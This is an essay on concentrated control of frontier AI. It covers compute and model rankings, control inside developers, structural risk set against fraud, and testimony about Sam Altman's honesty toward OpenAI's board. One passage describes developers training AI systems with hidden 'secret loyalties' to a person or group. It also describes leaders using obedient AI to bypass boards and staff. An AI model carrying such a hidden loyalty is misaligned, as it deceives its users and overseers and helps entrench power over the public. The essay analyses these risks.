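# Concentrated control over frontier AI: how a few developers could entrench themselves, and why the danger differs from fraud

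## Who builds the most advanced AI and who decides inside those companies

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Few companies qualify. As of December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest released models. Several Chinese companies are behind them, though estimates of the gap vary considerably depending on who measures it. Inside each company, a small number of people decide what to build, release and disclose. Concentration of control means that few people or firms decide how to build and use AI, either because there are few firms or because few people within a firm make the decisions.

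Some researchers think concentrated control over frontier AI endangers society even if nobody lies or breaks a law. AI may come to do much of the work that now takes thousands of willing people. Whoever directs the best systems could then become entrenched, meaning that rivals, owners, voters and courts could no longer realistically remove their power. Other writers expect competition to keep power spread out. The two groups disagree partly because they use "concentrated" to mean different things.

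### What it takes to train and run a frontier model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, computers adjust those numbers over huge amounts of text, code and images until the model predicts the material well. Developers then have the model attempt tasks and adjust it again according to which attempts succeed, a stage called reinforcement learning. Running the finished model takes the same kind of hardware as training, because every piece of every answer requires new calculations. The Chinese developer MiniMax says its newest model, M4, has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them for each word or part of a word (IT之家, *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中*, 2026). A model that size is far too large for one chip's memory, so even a company that only wants to run one needs many chips wired together.

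Developers of advanced AI need computing power, usually called compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, adds that they need cloud infrastructure, data, highly qualified staff, electricity, water and channels for reaching customers. They spend most of the money before the first sale, which favours firms that can pay for large projects themselves or reserve scarce capacity years ahead.

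Control of compute is even more concentrated than control of the models. According to Stead and Hobbs in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Of those three cloud companies, only Google also has one of the three leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of the compute they use. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, describes how the ChatGPT application calls the model GPT-4, which runs in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes. Two rival chatbots with different models may therefore rely on the same cloud provider, chip designer and chip manufacturer, which Marciniak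 calls "apparent product variety".

More compute does not reliably produce a better model, though. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, yet GPT-5 scored 150 on the group's index of general capability and Grok 4 scored 147. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 with under a tenth of GPT-5's training compute. Epoch marks the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, so the ratios could be far off. Still, skill and method seem to matter a lot, and a developer may need much less compute to catch up with a leading model than to build one first.

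### The frontier in December 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into a single Intelligence Index that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page. OpenAI took second place in mid-November (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), and Google took third a day later with Gemini 4 Neon (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The table compares these three companies with four Chinese developers. The scores for DeepSeek and Z.ai date from late October.

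| Developer | Country | Model | Index score | Can anyone download it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | No |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 | No |
| Google | US | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | No |
| MiniMax | China | M4 | 47 | No |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 47 | Not as of late October |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash | 32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 32 | Yes |

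Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, also train large models, but at the end of October neither had one that scored above 50.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The strongest Chinese models do not currently fit that description, although commentators often speak of "Chinese open-weight models" as one group. Moonshot had not released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro when Artificial Analysis tested it in October. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* page labels that model proprietary, but MiniMax presents it as a competitor among open models. The best downloadable models in October were 26 points behind the leader, more than twice the gap for Kimi.

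The 14-point gap between Google and MiniMax may be smaller than it looks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 when Artificial Analysis ran it at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task, so the compute spent running a single model can shift its score by 23 points. MiniMax went from 19 to 47 in a single generation. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every American model on one of the nine tests, which measures work in a computer terminal.

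The measured gap between models also depends on the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis moved to a new version of its index in late October, with more tests that developers cannot see in advance, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The gap between the top models also changed. Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that Google's model had tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53. Four weeks later, on the new version, the two models scored 50 and 57 respectively.

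Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have tended to match the best closed models within a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and a lag of six to seven months in October 2026 for cyber capabilities alone. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber capabilities. These estimates rest on different tests, so the rise from three to seven months is not a trend.

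The ranking of the leading developers is also unsettled. Before the November releases, Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI was two points ahead of Anthropic on Epoch's index but three behind on software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks, from chip design to law.

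All of these comparisons leave out models that outsiders cannot test. Developers use some models themselves before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, which is called internal deployment. A company's real lead may therefore be larger than public rankings show, and only the company knows by how much.

### Who holds authority inside a company

The chief executive runs the company day to day and has the most influence over which models it trains and when it releases them. The board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Shareholders elect the board, but their shares don't always carry equal votes. At Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, founders hold shares with extra votes, so one or two people can outvote all the other owners. Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, is a division of Alphabet, and its head answers to Alphabet's chief executive.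 Some developers have another body besides the board and shareholders. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and kept a nonprofit in its structure when it reorganised as a business, and Anthropic created a trust that can choose directors.

Chief executives are also constrained by their need for other people to carry out their plans, even though no charter sets this limit. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, points out in *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. Leaders of undertakings on that scale have to persuade their workers that the work is at least acceptable. If AI systems replace most of the staff, a few people at the top can act without that consent. Stead and Hobbs make the same point about boards and senior executives. Company leaders have had to rely on them, but a leader with loyal AI systems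 could increasingly bypass them. The argument is about what AI may become able to do, and it assumes that the AI systems obey. It is a reason to consider who holds control inside each firm as well as how many firms compete.

### Three meanings of "concentrated"

Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, separates three things that people often run together:

- **Development:** how few actors produce the most advanced models.
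- **Services:** how few companies host models and sell access to them.
- **Control:** how few people can direct AI systems and determine what tasks they perform. At one extreme every major system obeys a single president; at the other, billions of users each give their own instructions.

When a developer releases a model's weights, other companies can sell access to the model. Moonshot alone developed Kimi K2.5, but it released the weights, so companies such as Fireworks could host the model and offer customers an alternative supplier. MiniMax also developed its M4 model alone, but Artificial Analysis lists MiniMax as the only provider, so customers have no alternative.

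Barnett judged in 2024 that development was becoming concentrated and services were consolidating, but that control remained diffuse because so many users decided what to do with the systems. The leading developers have changed places since then, but this description still fits development fairly well. It fits control less well, because users choose the task but the provider decides which tasks it permits, what data it keeps and whose account it suspends. Marciniak calls this private governance and thinks it is most dangerous when people need the service to take part in economic or social life, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it decides, and have no effective way to appeal.

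Barnett argues that a single unified AI agent hostile to humanity becomes less plausible when many users direct AI to many ends. This argument holds only if the systems do what their users tell them. A developer could train an AI system to have a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. 80,000 Hours warns that such loyalties could be very hard for outsiders to detect, especially if one company's AI is much more sophisticated than everyone else's. Wide use is therefore evidence of diffuse control but not proof, because a few people at the developer could use secret loyalties to keep control while millions of customers appear to direct the systems.

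Concentration of power among firms also differs from concentration within a firm. Suppose ten companies had equally good models and equal market shares, but each had a founder who held most of the votes and had replaced most of the staff with AI. No firm would dominate, yet the ten founders would control the industry. Conversely, one company could have the only frontier model but need its board, its staff and an outside regulator to agree before a release. It would be a monopoly, but no one person could act alone. Breaking up a monopoly would not limit the control that founders hold within their own companies.

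### When a lead becomes entrenchment

A developer can have the most advanced AI and still be displaced. Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration by three components, all of which must be present. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power. That actor or group must use the power to severely disempower a majority of people politically, economically, by force or through control of information. And the disempowerment must become structurally entrenched, so that it "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

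A company that has the best model for two years until a rival overtakes it probably meets the acquisition component, since for those two years nobody else could match its capabilities. It does not meet the disempowerment component just by selling a better product, though it might if it used the product to dictate terms to governments that cannot function without it. The rival's success is strong evidence against entrenchment. If customers and public agencies can move to the rival, the company's advantage was temporary and it falls outside the definition.

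But the rival may have overtaken it only on tests. Stead and Hobbs list technological dependency as a route to entrenchment separate from a capability lead that reinforces itself. If tax offices, hospitals and armies rebuilt their systems around the first company's model during those two years and let the alternatives lapse, the company could keep much of its power with the second-best model in the world. A chief executive whom no board can dismiss has entrenched control of a firm, which may matter a great deal, but under the definition this is not extreme power concentration unless the firm itself holds that kind of power over most people.

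Twenty months into the lead, nobody could have known for certain whether it would last. According to 80,000 Hours, AI that automates AI research could let one developer pull ahead permanently, or the acceleration could fade and let the others catch up.

Recent leads have been short. Google released no new proprietary model above its lighter Flash class for more than seven months, then returned to the top three at the end of September 2026. It took first place on 28 October (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026) and lost it to Anthropic in November. No single company looks entrenched on this evidence. However, first place passed between companies that already had enormous resources, so these changes are little evidence of whether a newcomer could take it. The definition also covers a small group of actors, not just a single one.

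## How structural risk differs from fraud

A developer could entrench itself without lying. Some people who distrust AI companies compare them with FTX or Theranos, whose founders went to prison for fraud. The comparison implies that the remedy is to find the lie, prosecute the liar and repay the victims. That remedy works fairly well against fraud, but much less well against power that a company has won lawfully.

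### The elements of fraud

Fraud, in the ordinary sense, means knowingly deceiving someone about a material fact so that they rely on it and lose by it. California judges explain this to civil juries in standard wording from the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1900. Intentional Misrepresentation* (2024). The wording has seven points, and the court decisions listed under it add that the fact must be material. Together they come to five elements, and a plaintiff has to prove all of them:

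1. False statement: the defendant told the plaintiff that something was true when it was not. Predictions do not usually count, and neither does sales talk, unless it concerns a product's safety.
2. Materiality: the fact mattered to the decision.
3. Knowledge: the defendant knew that the statement was false, or made it recklessly without regard for whether it was true.
4. Reliance: the defendant wanted the plaintiff to act on the statement, and the plaintiff reasonably did.
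5. Loss: the plaintiff suffered harm, and relying on the statement was a substantial factor in causing it.

How much a fact has to matter for a lie about it to count as fraud is not settled. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) describes a broad test, under which a falsehood is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it when deciding what to do. Under a narrower test, the falsehood has to go to the very essence of the bargain.

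Silence is usually lawful, but a misleading partial disclosure can be fraud. A companion instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1901. Concealment* (2025), covers defendants who disclose some facts but intentionally withhold others, making the disclosure deceptive. A developer that published only the safety tests its model passed might fall under this rule if a customer relied on them and lost money.

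Federal prosecutors do not have to prove the last element, loss. In *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025), a painting contractor had won public work in Philadelphia by falsely promising to buy its supplies from a disadvantaged business. The contractor did the painting to the state's satisfaction and made a gross profit of over $20 million. The Supreme Court still upheld its wire fraud conviction, because the contractor had used a material lie to get the state's money. Justice Gorsuch objected that this reasoning would make a federal criminal of a babysitter who hid her criminal record, even if she took excellent care of the children. The majority replied that the materiality requirement keeps everyday misstatements out of court. That requirement may not protect the babysitter, since most parents would care about a criminal record.

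### Theranos and FTX

Elizabeth Holmes founded the blood-testing company Theranos in 2003. She told investors that its small analyser could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood, but the company ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Theranos told investors to expect more than $100 million in revenue for 2014 but took in little more than $100,000. Investors put in over $700 million and lost nearly all of it, and some patients received unreliable results.

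The Wall Street Journal began to expose Theranos in October 2015, and the company dissolved in 2018. In 2022, a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. The judge sentenced her to more than eleven years in prison. A separate jury convicted her former deputy, Ramesh Balwani, of defrauding both investors and patients.

Customers deposited money with FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, to trade. According to the appeal ruling on FindLaw, prosecutors argued that its co-founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised customers that their funds would be secure. Neumeister (2026), in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, reports that the judges found he had moved billions of dollars for his own use while giving such reassurances, and had falsified business records to hide it. In early November 2022, the news site CoinDesk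 reported that much of the balance sheet of his trading firm, Alameda Research, consisted of a token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy nine days after the report.

The trial judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. He sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison and, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*, ordered him to forfeit $11 billion.

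Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that FTX had always had more assets than debts. Some of its investments did turn out very well, and White notes in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal* that a stake in Anthropic helped substantially to repay FTX's customers. In *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026), three Second Circuit judges upheld the conviction. Relying on *Kousisis*, they held that any later rise in the value of those assets was irrelevant because he had lied to get the money, whether or not he had meant anyone to lose it.

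### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to sorting AI risks into only misuse and accidents. In misuse, someone uses AI unethically, for instance by faking a video for political purposes. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. They wanted to add a structural perspective on how technology changes people's incentives and the environment in which they make decisions.

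They illustrate this with the First World War. On one prominent account, which historians still debate, European railway timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The railways worked as designed and nobody misused them. One of their examples for AI is monopoly. If AI gives companies growing advantages as they get bigger, markets may become monopolistic even though no system malfunctions and no one obviously misuses it.

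Structural risk comes from how power, incentives and information are arranged, and it can arise without anyone breaking the law. Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify it by imagining one person behaving better. If the risk would stay about the same, the cause is probably structural.

The three categories overlap, though. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency braking. The engineers feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The crash was an accident with structural causes. Fraud can have structural causes too, and a structural danger can make fraud easier.

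### Where the two part ways

The table compares fraud with the kind of structural risk that matters most here, which comes from concentrated control of AI.

| | Fraud | Concentrated control |
|---|---|---|
| Does it need a lie? | Yes, about a material fact | No |
| Who suffers? | Mainly the people who believed the lie and paid | Anyone subject to the decisions, including people who never used the product |
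| Does the product's success or failure cause the harm? | Usually failure | Usually success |
| Does exposure end it? | Often | Not by itself |
| Can a court repair it? | In part | Rarely |

Fraud does not always involve a bad product, but the Theranos fraud did. If the company's analyser had worked as Elizabeth Holmes described, patients would have had cheap, reliable tests and investors would probably have made money. An AI system can create structural risk even when it works as its developer describes, because the better it is, the more people and institutions come to depend on it, and the more power its developer has over them.

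Exposure works against fraud because fraud depends on its victims continuing to believe in it. FTX collapsed within days of exposure, but Theranos survived the first newspaper reports by almost three years. Concentrated control may involve nothing hidden. Anyone can find out that the founders of Meta and Alphabet hold shares with extra votes, but this knowledge doesn't reduce their voting power. Publicity might still persuade lawmakers to act.

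Even for fraud, repair is incomplete. FTX's bankruptcy plan valued customers' holdings at November 2022 prices, so customers who got back every dollar they were owed still missed the later rise in cryptocurrency. A court could still calculate their losses in dollars, but nobody knows how to do that for a population's loss of influence over its government. Antitrust courts can order a dominant company to sell parts of itself, but they normally have to find unlawful conduct first, and in the United States it is lawful to win a monopoly by having the better product. If a developer had become powerful enough to ignore courts, legal remedies would be of little use.

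### Four test cases

Suppose a developer tells investors that it took in $10 billion last year, when it really took in $6 billion. This would be a nearly pure case of fraud. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Securities Fraud*, one federal appeals court has required shareholders who sue to show the same five elements in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. Investors who overpaid could sue once the truth came out and the shares fell.

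A developer that defrauded its investors would not necessarily put the public in greater danger. It might if it spent the money it raised on chips and pulled well ahead of its rivals before anyone found out. The investors could then even end up richer, with no loss to sue over. Prosecutors could still bring charges, as they did against Bankman-Fried, but a conviction would not take away the company's lead.

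A dropped safety promise is much harder to call fraud. A developer might promise never to release a model that fails a certain safety test, then abandon the promise two years later and release one. Its investors lose nothing and may gain. Hall, in a legal explainer on misrepresentation, says that a broken promise is fraud only if the person never meant to keep it. Proving that would take evidence from the time of the promise, such as an email in which an executive planned to ignore it. If the company meant the promise and later changed its mind under competitive pressure, there was no fraud. The people exposed to the unsafe model are mostly members of the public, who gave the company no money and signed no contract.

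The answer could change if the developer had used the promise to obtain money. If a government department had bought the system because of the safety commitment, and the company had never intended to honour it, the facts would look a lot like those of the Philadelphia painters. It could be fraud even if the department lost nothing. The same promise could therefore be fraud against one customer and only a broken promise to everyone else.

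Lying to legislators in testimony is usually not fraud. Suppose an executive tells a committee that her company tests every model for its ability to help build weapons, knowing it has skipped several, and the committee drops a bill that would have required the tests. The legislators relied on a falsehood, but they handed over no money or property. The Supreme Court pointed out in *Kousisis* that schemes aimed at the government's regulatory power are not wire fraud. Separate statutes cover false statements in federal matters, and lying under oath can be perjury.

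So she might well go to prison. But the harm was that the law didn't pass, and a conviction several years later would not enact it. It would also be hard to prove that the committee would have approved the bill if she had told the truth. The damage is structural because one person's lie leaves the whole industry under weaker rules, including competitors who said nothing false.

Finally, suppose a chief executive has never misled anyone, and most hospitals, banks and ministries depend on her company's AI system. She alone decides which version they get and whether to release the next one, and she says so openly. She has committed no fraud, and there is nothing to expose. But she might still misjudge a danger, favour one party in an election because she sincerely thinks it would govern better, or retire and hand her position to somebody worse.

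In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, the AI critic Gary Marcus asks readers whether they would want OpenAI's chief executive to decide alone whether to release a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. Marcus asks because he distrusts Altman, but the question applies equally to someone he trusts, since an honest person can also misjudge whether a model would help someone build a bioweapon.

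This case does not fit Zwetsloot and Dafoe's description perfectly, because they had in mind situations in which one person's behaviour makes little difference, and here the executive's behaviour makes an enormous difference. But the powers of her position do not depend on her. If the board replaced her with another honest executive and left those powers unchanged, the public would be exposed to that person's mistakes instead. The cause is structural in this sense, even though any particular disaster might result from one person's decision.

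### The view that the main danger is financial

Some critics have a more ordinary fear, that an AI company will turn out to be a bad investment or a scam. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman. Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman’s Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report* repeats its quote from an unnamed senior executive at Microsoft, OpenAI's long-standing partner, who saw a "small but real chance" that Altman would eventually be remembered as a scammer on the level of Bernie Madoff or Bankman-Fried. Madoff paid his earlier investors with money from later ones until his scheme collapsed in 2008.

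The remark by a senior person at Microsoft is weak evidence of fraud. The speaker may know a good deal about how OpenAI does business, but was guessing about Altman's future reputation and called the chance small. The speaker didn't identify a false statement or anyone who lost money. Gizmodo's article includes no reply from Altman to the remark.

The doubts about OpenAI's finances are more specific. Gizmodo, citing The Information, says Altman was committing the company to spend $600 billion over five years, and that OpenAI was expected to burn more than $200 billion before it made money. He reportedly wanted to take the company public as early as the last quarter of 2026. The chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, reportedly thought the company would not be ready that year and did not yet believe revenue growth could support the commitments. A $100 billion deal with the chipmaker Nvidia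 also did not go ahead in the form first announced.

If those reports are accurate, OpenAI was taking a very large risk and two of its senior people disagreed about it, but this does not show that anyone deceived investors. A company can disclose its losses honestly and still go bankrupt by spending too much. Forecasts are also a weak basis for a fraud case, because a wrong prediction is not usually a false statement of fact. Friar's reported doubts would matter more if OpenAI had told investors at the time that its finance team was confident.

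Better evidence of fraud would look like what investigators found at Theranos and FTX. Audited accounts might contradict the revenue figures a company gave investors, or its records might list customers who did not exist. Internal tests might show that a product could not do what the sales staff promised. A supplier might also have given a developer the money to buy its chips without disclosing it, while both recorded the purchase as ordinary business. A public share offering helps settle such questions because the company must publish audited accounts and is legally liable if they are false. The same applies to Anthropic, Google and any other developer that raises or spends money on this scale.

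There is also a financial danger that does not depend on deception. Gizmodo mentions experts who think the investment around OpenAI is propping up the whole American economy. If they are right, a collapse would take jobs from people who had never bought a share or used ChatGPT. That would also be a structural risk, but from fragile finances rather than concentrated control.

A developer that runs out of money is unlikely to hold lasting power, so strong evidence that OpenAI was heading for insolvency would be a reason to worry less about OpenAI entrenching itself. That evidence would have little bearing on the other leading developers, some of which might gain from OpenAI's failure.

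One company can also pose both dangers at once. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, discuss how Altman sells OpenAI's products to regulators and world leaders as well as to investors. If any developer exaggerated its systems' safety to all of these audiences, exposing the lie would help the investors most. They might have a fraud claim, but regulators might already have written weaker rules and governments might already depend on the systems.

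A fraud case could even concentrate control further. FTX's administrators sold its Anthropic shares to raise money for creditors. If administrators sold off a failed AI developer, its most valuable assets would include its model weights and its access to compute, and the most likely buyers would be the few companies able to use them. Fewer companies would then control frontier AI, even if the founder went to prison and the investors got all their money back.

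## Why a dishonest leader weakens oversight

One person's control over a powerful AI company might be acceptable if others could reliably stop that person from making a terrible decision. Directors, senior staff, investors and regulators are supposed to do this, but much of what they know about the company comes from its chief executive. A chief executive who misleads them can keep them from intervening without taking away any of their formal powers.

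### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Overseers depend on the leader for information. Most directors have other jobs and attend a limited number of meetings, and regulators usually see even less.
2. The leader gains by shading that information. A chief executive who wants to launch a product next month can avoid a delay by telling the board that the safety team is satisfied.
3. Each deception is too small to trigger action. Few boards would dismiss a successful chief executive over one false statement that might have been a misunderstanding.
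4. The decisions at stake are hard to reverse. If a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, it can't get the copies back when the board discovers the truth a year later.

If all four are true, overseers can still intervene but do not know when they should, and they may find out too late. The checks that were supposed to make concentrated control safe would then fail.

A leader's small deceptions can go unpunished for a long time if no one person knows about many of them. Suppose directors start out thinking there is a 5% chance that their chief executive is habitually dishonest, and that each suspicious incident is twice as likely under a dishonest leader as under a careless one. A director who knows of one incident should raise the estimate to about 10%, which is hardly grounds for dismissal, while a director who knows of ten should raise it to about 98%. But if ten directors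 each know of a different incident and never share what they know, each one's estimate stays at about 10%.

This calculation assumes that the incidents are independent. Ten stories from one colleague, who may have misunderstood something or hold a grudge, are much weaker evidence than ten separate observations. And anyone who sets out to collect bad examples will find some about almost any executive. Both problems affect the evidence about OpenAI.

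### The New Yorker investigation

OpenAI is the best-documented case, because several people who worked closely with Sam Altman wrote down their concerns and later testified under oath. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz interviewed more than 100 people and spoke to Altman more than a dozen times for their April 2026 New Yorker investigation, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" They discussed it on the magazine's radio programme, in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*.

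The article drew on two sets of documents. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who sat on its board, compiled one of them for the independent directors in 2023. In sworn testimony (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), he confirmed that his 52-page memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman, but did not send him the memo because he believed Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions disappear. He also wrote a similar memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

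The other set consists of notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. The AI blogger thezvi quotes several of the article's passages about these notes in *OpenAI #16*. Amodei concluded that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." According to the notes, Altman once told Amodei and his sister Daniela that a senior executive had accused them of plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied saying anything. A person briefed on the exchange told the magazine that Altman then denied making the claim. Altman remembered it differently and said he had accused the Amodeis only of "political behavior."

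The article also reports that Altman did not tell the board about a safety problem. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before finishing a mandatory safety review. As Tasha McCauley, then a director, was leaving a board meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the board without mentioning it. Microsoft made the release, so the complaint against Altman is that he didn't tell the board. He may have forgotten it or thought it minor, but directors responsible for safety would probably have wanted to judge that for themselves.

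Farrow and Marantz found no single decisive proof in either set of documents. They described "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", such as offering two people the same job or telling conflicting stories about who would appear on a live stream. Marantz said the public would have known long before if the memos had contained one simple piece of proof. Some directors still found the pattern convincing. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), they thought Altman's role entrusted him with humanity's future and that he could not be trusted with it.

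Farrow said that most of the people the reporters interviewed felt they couldn't rely on what Altman told them, though people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. The reporters also interviewed Altman's defenders, and Farrow said he did not come away thinking Altman was a villain. Even thezvi, who thinks the answer to the question in the article's title is obviously no, thought the article sometimes made ordinary events look suspicious.

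### Musk v. OpenAI

A month later, many of the same people gave evidence in court. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He later started a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a commercial business, that they had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). He wanted $150 billion redirected to charity, the new corporate structure undone, and both men removed from their posts.

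OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI also said Musk sued because he could not have sole control of the company.

Musk's lawyers made Altman's honesty central to the case. Their lead lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that if they did not believe Altman, the defendants could not win. While cross-examining Altman, he cited statements by eight witnesses, including Musk, that Altman had misled or lied to people, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

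Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave perhaps the most damaging testimony. When a lawyer asked whether she had thought Altman was honest by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered, "Not always." According to AI Directory, she also said Altman had falsely told her that the legal team had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviews models before release. She asked Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and his account did not match Altman's. She sent the model to the board.

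Helen Toner, a former director, testified that the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 over a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than for any single reason (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

Altman rejected this account. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Molo first asked him whether he was completely trustworthy, and he answered, "I believe so." Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest with him in all their direct dealings. Bret Taylor, who joined the board after Altman's return and now chairs it, said Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest. OpenAI's lead lawyer accused Musk's side of "character assassination".

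On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for filing his claims. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported its finding, adopted it, and dismissed the case. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), the jurors answered only questions about timing and did not rule on the allegations. Musk announced that he would appeal.

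Altman won, but the court did not decide whether he had been dishonest. The testimony is still stronger evidence than the anonymous remarks in a magazine, because witnesses gave it under threat of perjury and the other side could question them. Most of it was about events several years old, though, and the lawsuit left the same people in charge.

Investors could respond to the testimony even though the court did not rule on it. James Rubinowitz, a trial lawyer, told Reuters that institutional investors would use the transcript to judge Altman's credibility before buying shares in a public offering. But Altman confirmed in September that OpenAI would not go public this year, Fortune reported.

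### How well the case fits the argument

The former directors depended on Altman for information. McCauley testified that OpenAI's nonprofit structure worked only if the leadership kept the board informed, and that the directors "had real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them. Piedmont Exedra's daily trial coverage also reports testimony from David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, who considered it unacceptable for a chief executive to give a board incomplete or unreliable information. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and his opinion relied on facts that Musk's lawyers had asked him to assume.

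However, the directors had sources other than Altman. An employee told McCauley about India, and Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. Staff had also stopped a plan themselves, which they could do because executives had told them about it. Years earlier, OpenAI executives had discussed making countries, including China and Russia, compete to fund or buy the company's technology. After they explained the plan at a company meeting, several employees talked about quitting, and the company dropped it. Brockman told the New Yorker he had not been serious, and OpenAI described the plan as one of many ideas it had considered.

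Altman might have gained financially by shading information. Court documents showed that he had billions of dollars invested in companies that did business with OpenAI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) names the payments company Stripe, the chip company Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. Altman testified that he generally recused himself when there might be a conflict. These investments are evidence that he had a motive, but they don't show that he lied. Saving time is probably a more common motive, since a model that skips a safety review can reach customers sooner.

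Small deceptions can trigger action once they form a pattern, as they eventually did when the directors removed Altman, although he was back within days. Sutskever had considered proposing the removal for at least a year, and testified that he had been waiting until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". So the delay depended on who sat on the board as well as on how serious each incident looked.

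The case offers the least support for the premise that the decisions are hard to reverse. Most of the alleged deceptions concerned jobs, office politics and company procedure. thezvi argues that the India release did have a permanent effect, because a chatbot persona called Sydney ended up in the training data of later models. That effect is strange, but not catastrophic. Someone who doubts that AI will ever involve decisions dangerous enough to matter could accept everything else and conclude only that OpenAI was badly managed. The worry is mostly that the same habits will continue as the systems become more powerful. McCauley testified that the board had expected the stakes for safety to "get a lot higher".

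### Altman's explanations

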